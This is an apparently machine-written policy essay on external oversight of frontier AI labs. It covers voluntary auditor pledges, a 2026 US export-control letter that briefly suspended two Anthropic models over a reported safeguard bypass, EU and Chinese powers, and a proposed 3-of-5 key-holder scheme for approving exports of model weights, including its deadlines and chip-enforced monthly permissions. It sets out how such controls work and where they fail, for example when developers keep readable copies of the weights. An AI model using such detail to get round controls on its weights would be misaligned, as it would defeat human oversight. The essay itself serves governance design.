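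The auditors that AI labs have pledged to hire will monitor safety, but the published commitments don't give them a key. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could warn that a training run was dangerous, and the company could start it anyway.

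The executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary preview of some models for the US government, does not give the government a key either. The government gains no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Ten days after that order, the US government showed that it could block access by other means. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't easily separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it suspended both models for everyone.

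The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after a review with Anthropic.

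The episode shows how an outsider's veto works when one official holds it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

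The government's authority to do this is open to challenge. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter targeted the models themselves, but customers receive only the models' answers. The export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, and the department has previously said that potential access doesn't count as a release. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it.

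Other governments have some binding powers over models that companies offer to the public. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold that triggers extra duties. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, and can fine the company for refusing. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and official registration before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public.

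None of these powers amounts to a shared key. The EU's powers cover models on its market, China's cover services for its public, and the American ones cover exports. No law or international agreement in force appears to require a company to get an independent outsider's approval before it starts a large training run or copies weights between two sites in its own country.

That may change in the United States. AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, but in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the outlook to shift when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. President Trump could still veto a bill. Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei wants a law to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of frontier development.

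### A 3-of-5 scheme for exporting weights

Imagine that an American developer wants to run a copy of its model in a data centre in Japan. The developer applies but holds no key, because it has already decided in favour. The five holders are:

- the US regulator
- an audit firm based outside the United States, which a public body appoints and pays
- an international AI agency
- two other governments, which the participating states elect

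No country may control more than two holders, so no government can reach the threshold through its own companies and officials. Japan can't vote on this request because it wants the copy. If it holds one of the elected seats, a deputy state votes in its place.

The procedure has a timetable:

1. On day 0, the developer submits the model's fingerprint, the list of machines that will run it, the people who will have access and the date on which the copy will expire.
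2. By day 10, the auditor and an inspector from one of the elected governments visit the Japanese site separately and report to all five holders.
3. By day 14, each holder votes yes or no and gives written reasons. If a holder misses the deadline, a named deputy has three more days.
4. Three votes in favour authorise one copy to the listed machines within seven days. Otherwise the request fails, and the developer may apply again after 60 days, or sooner if it has fixed the problem.
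5. The machines in Japan need a new permission every month. It arrives automatically unless two holders object, in which case the copy stops for up to a week while all five vote again.

A missing vote on the initial request never counts as approval, since otherwise a developer could benefit from a holder's illness or a broken connection. Silence counts as approval only for the monthly renewals, because the holders have already approved the copy. One holder may pause a transfer for 72 hours, but only once per request. The monthly permissions work only if the chips can enforce them, and current chips can't do that reliably when their owner tries to bypass them.

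A tie is impossible when all five holders vote. Empty seats are the main cause of deadlock. The threshold stays at three when a holder leaves, because lowering it would reward anyone who could force a holder out. With the 10% error rates used above, one empty seat raises the chance of blocking a good request from 0.86% to 5.2%. Two empty seats raise it to 27%, because each remaining holder then has a veto.

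The deputy therefore takes over at once, and the body that chose the original holder has 30 days to name a successor. If it doesn't, the international agency picks one from a list that all the participating states approved in advance. The participating states choose the successor for the agency's own seat. No government may replace its delegate while a request is pending, because it could otherwise dismiss someone over how they intend to vote.

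Replacing a holder also means replacing their key. Each holder signs with a separate key, and the machines keep a list of the valid ones. Changing the list requires signatures from the appointing body and three sitting holders, including deputies. This prevents the appointing body from quietly giving itself a second key and a majority of the holders from expelling the minority.

Two weeks is too long to wait if attackers are already inside the developer's data centre, so the holders approve two refuges in advance. In an emergency, the developer may send an encrypted copy to either refuge immediately and must tell the holders within an hour. Nobody can run that copy until three holders release the decryption key, so the developer can save the model without gaining a new place to use it.

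The US government could still refuse a licence for an export that the holders had approved. The developer would lose business, but the refusal wouldn't put another copy at risk. A government order forcing the developer to export a copy after the holders had refused would be more dangerous. The five keys could prevent that export only if the developer had no readable copy of the weights outside the arrangement, and today's developers all have one.
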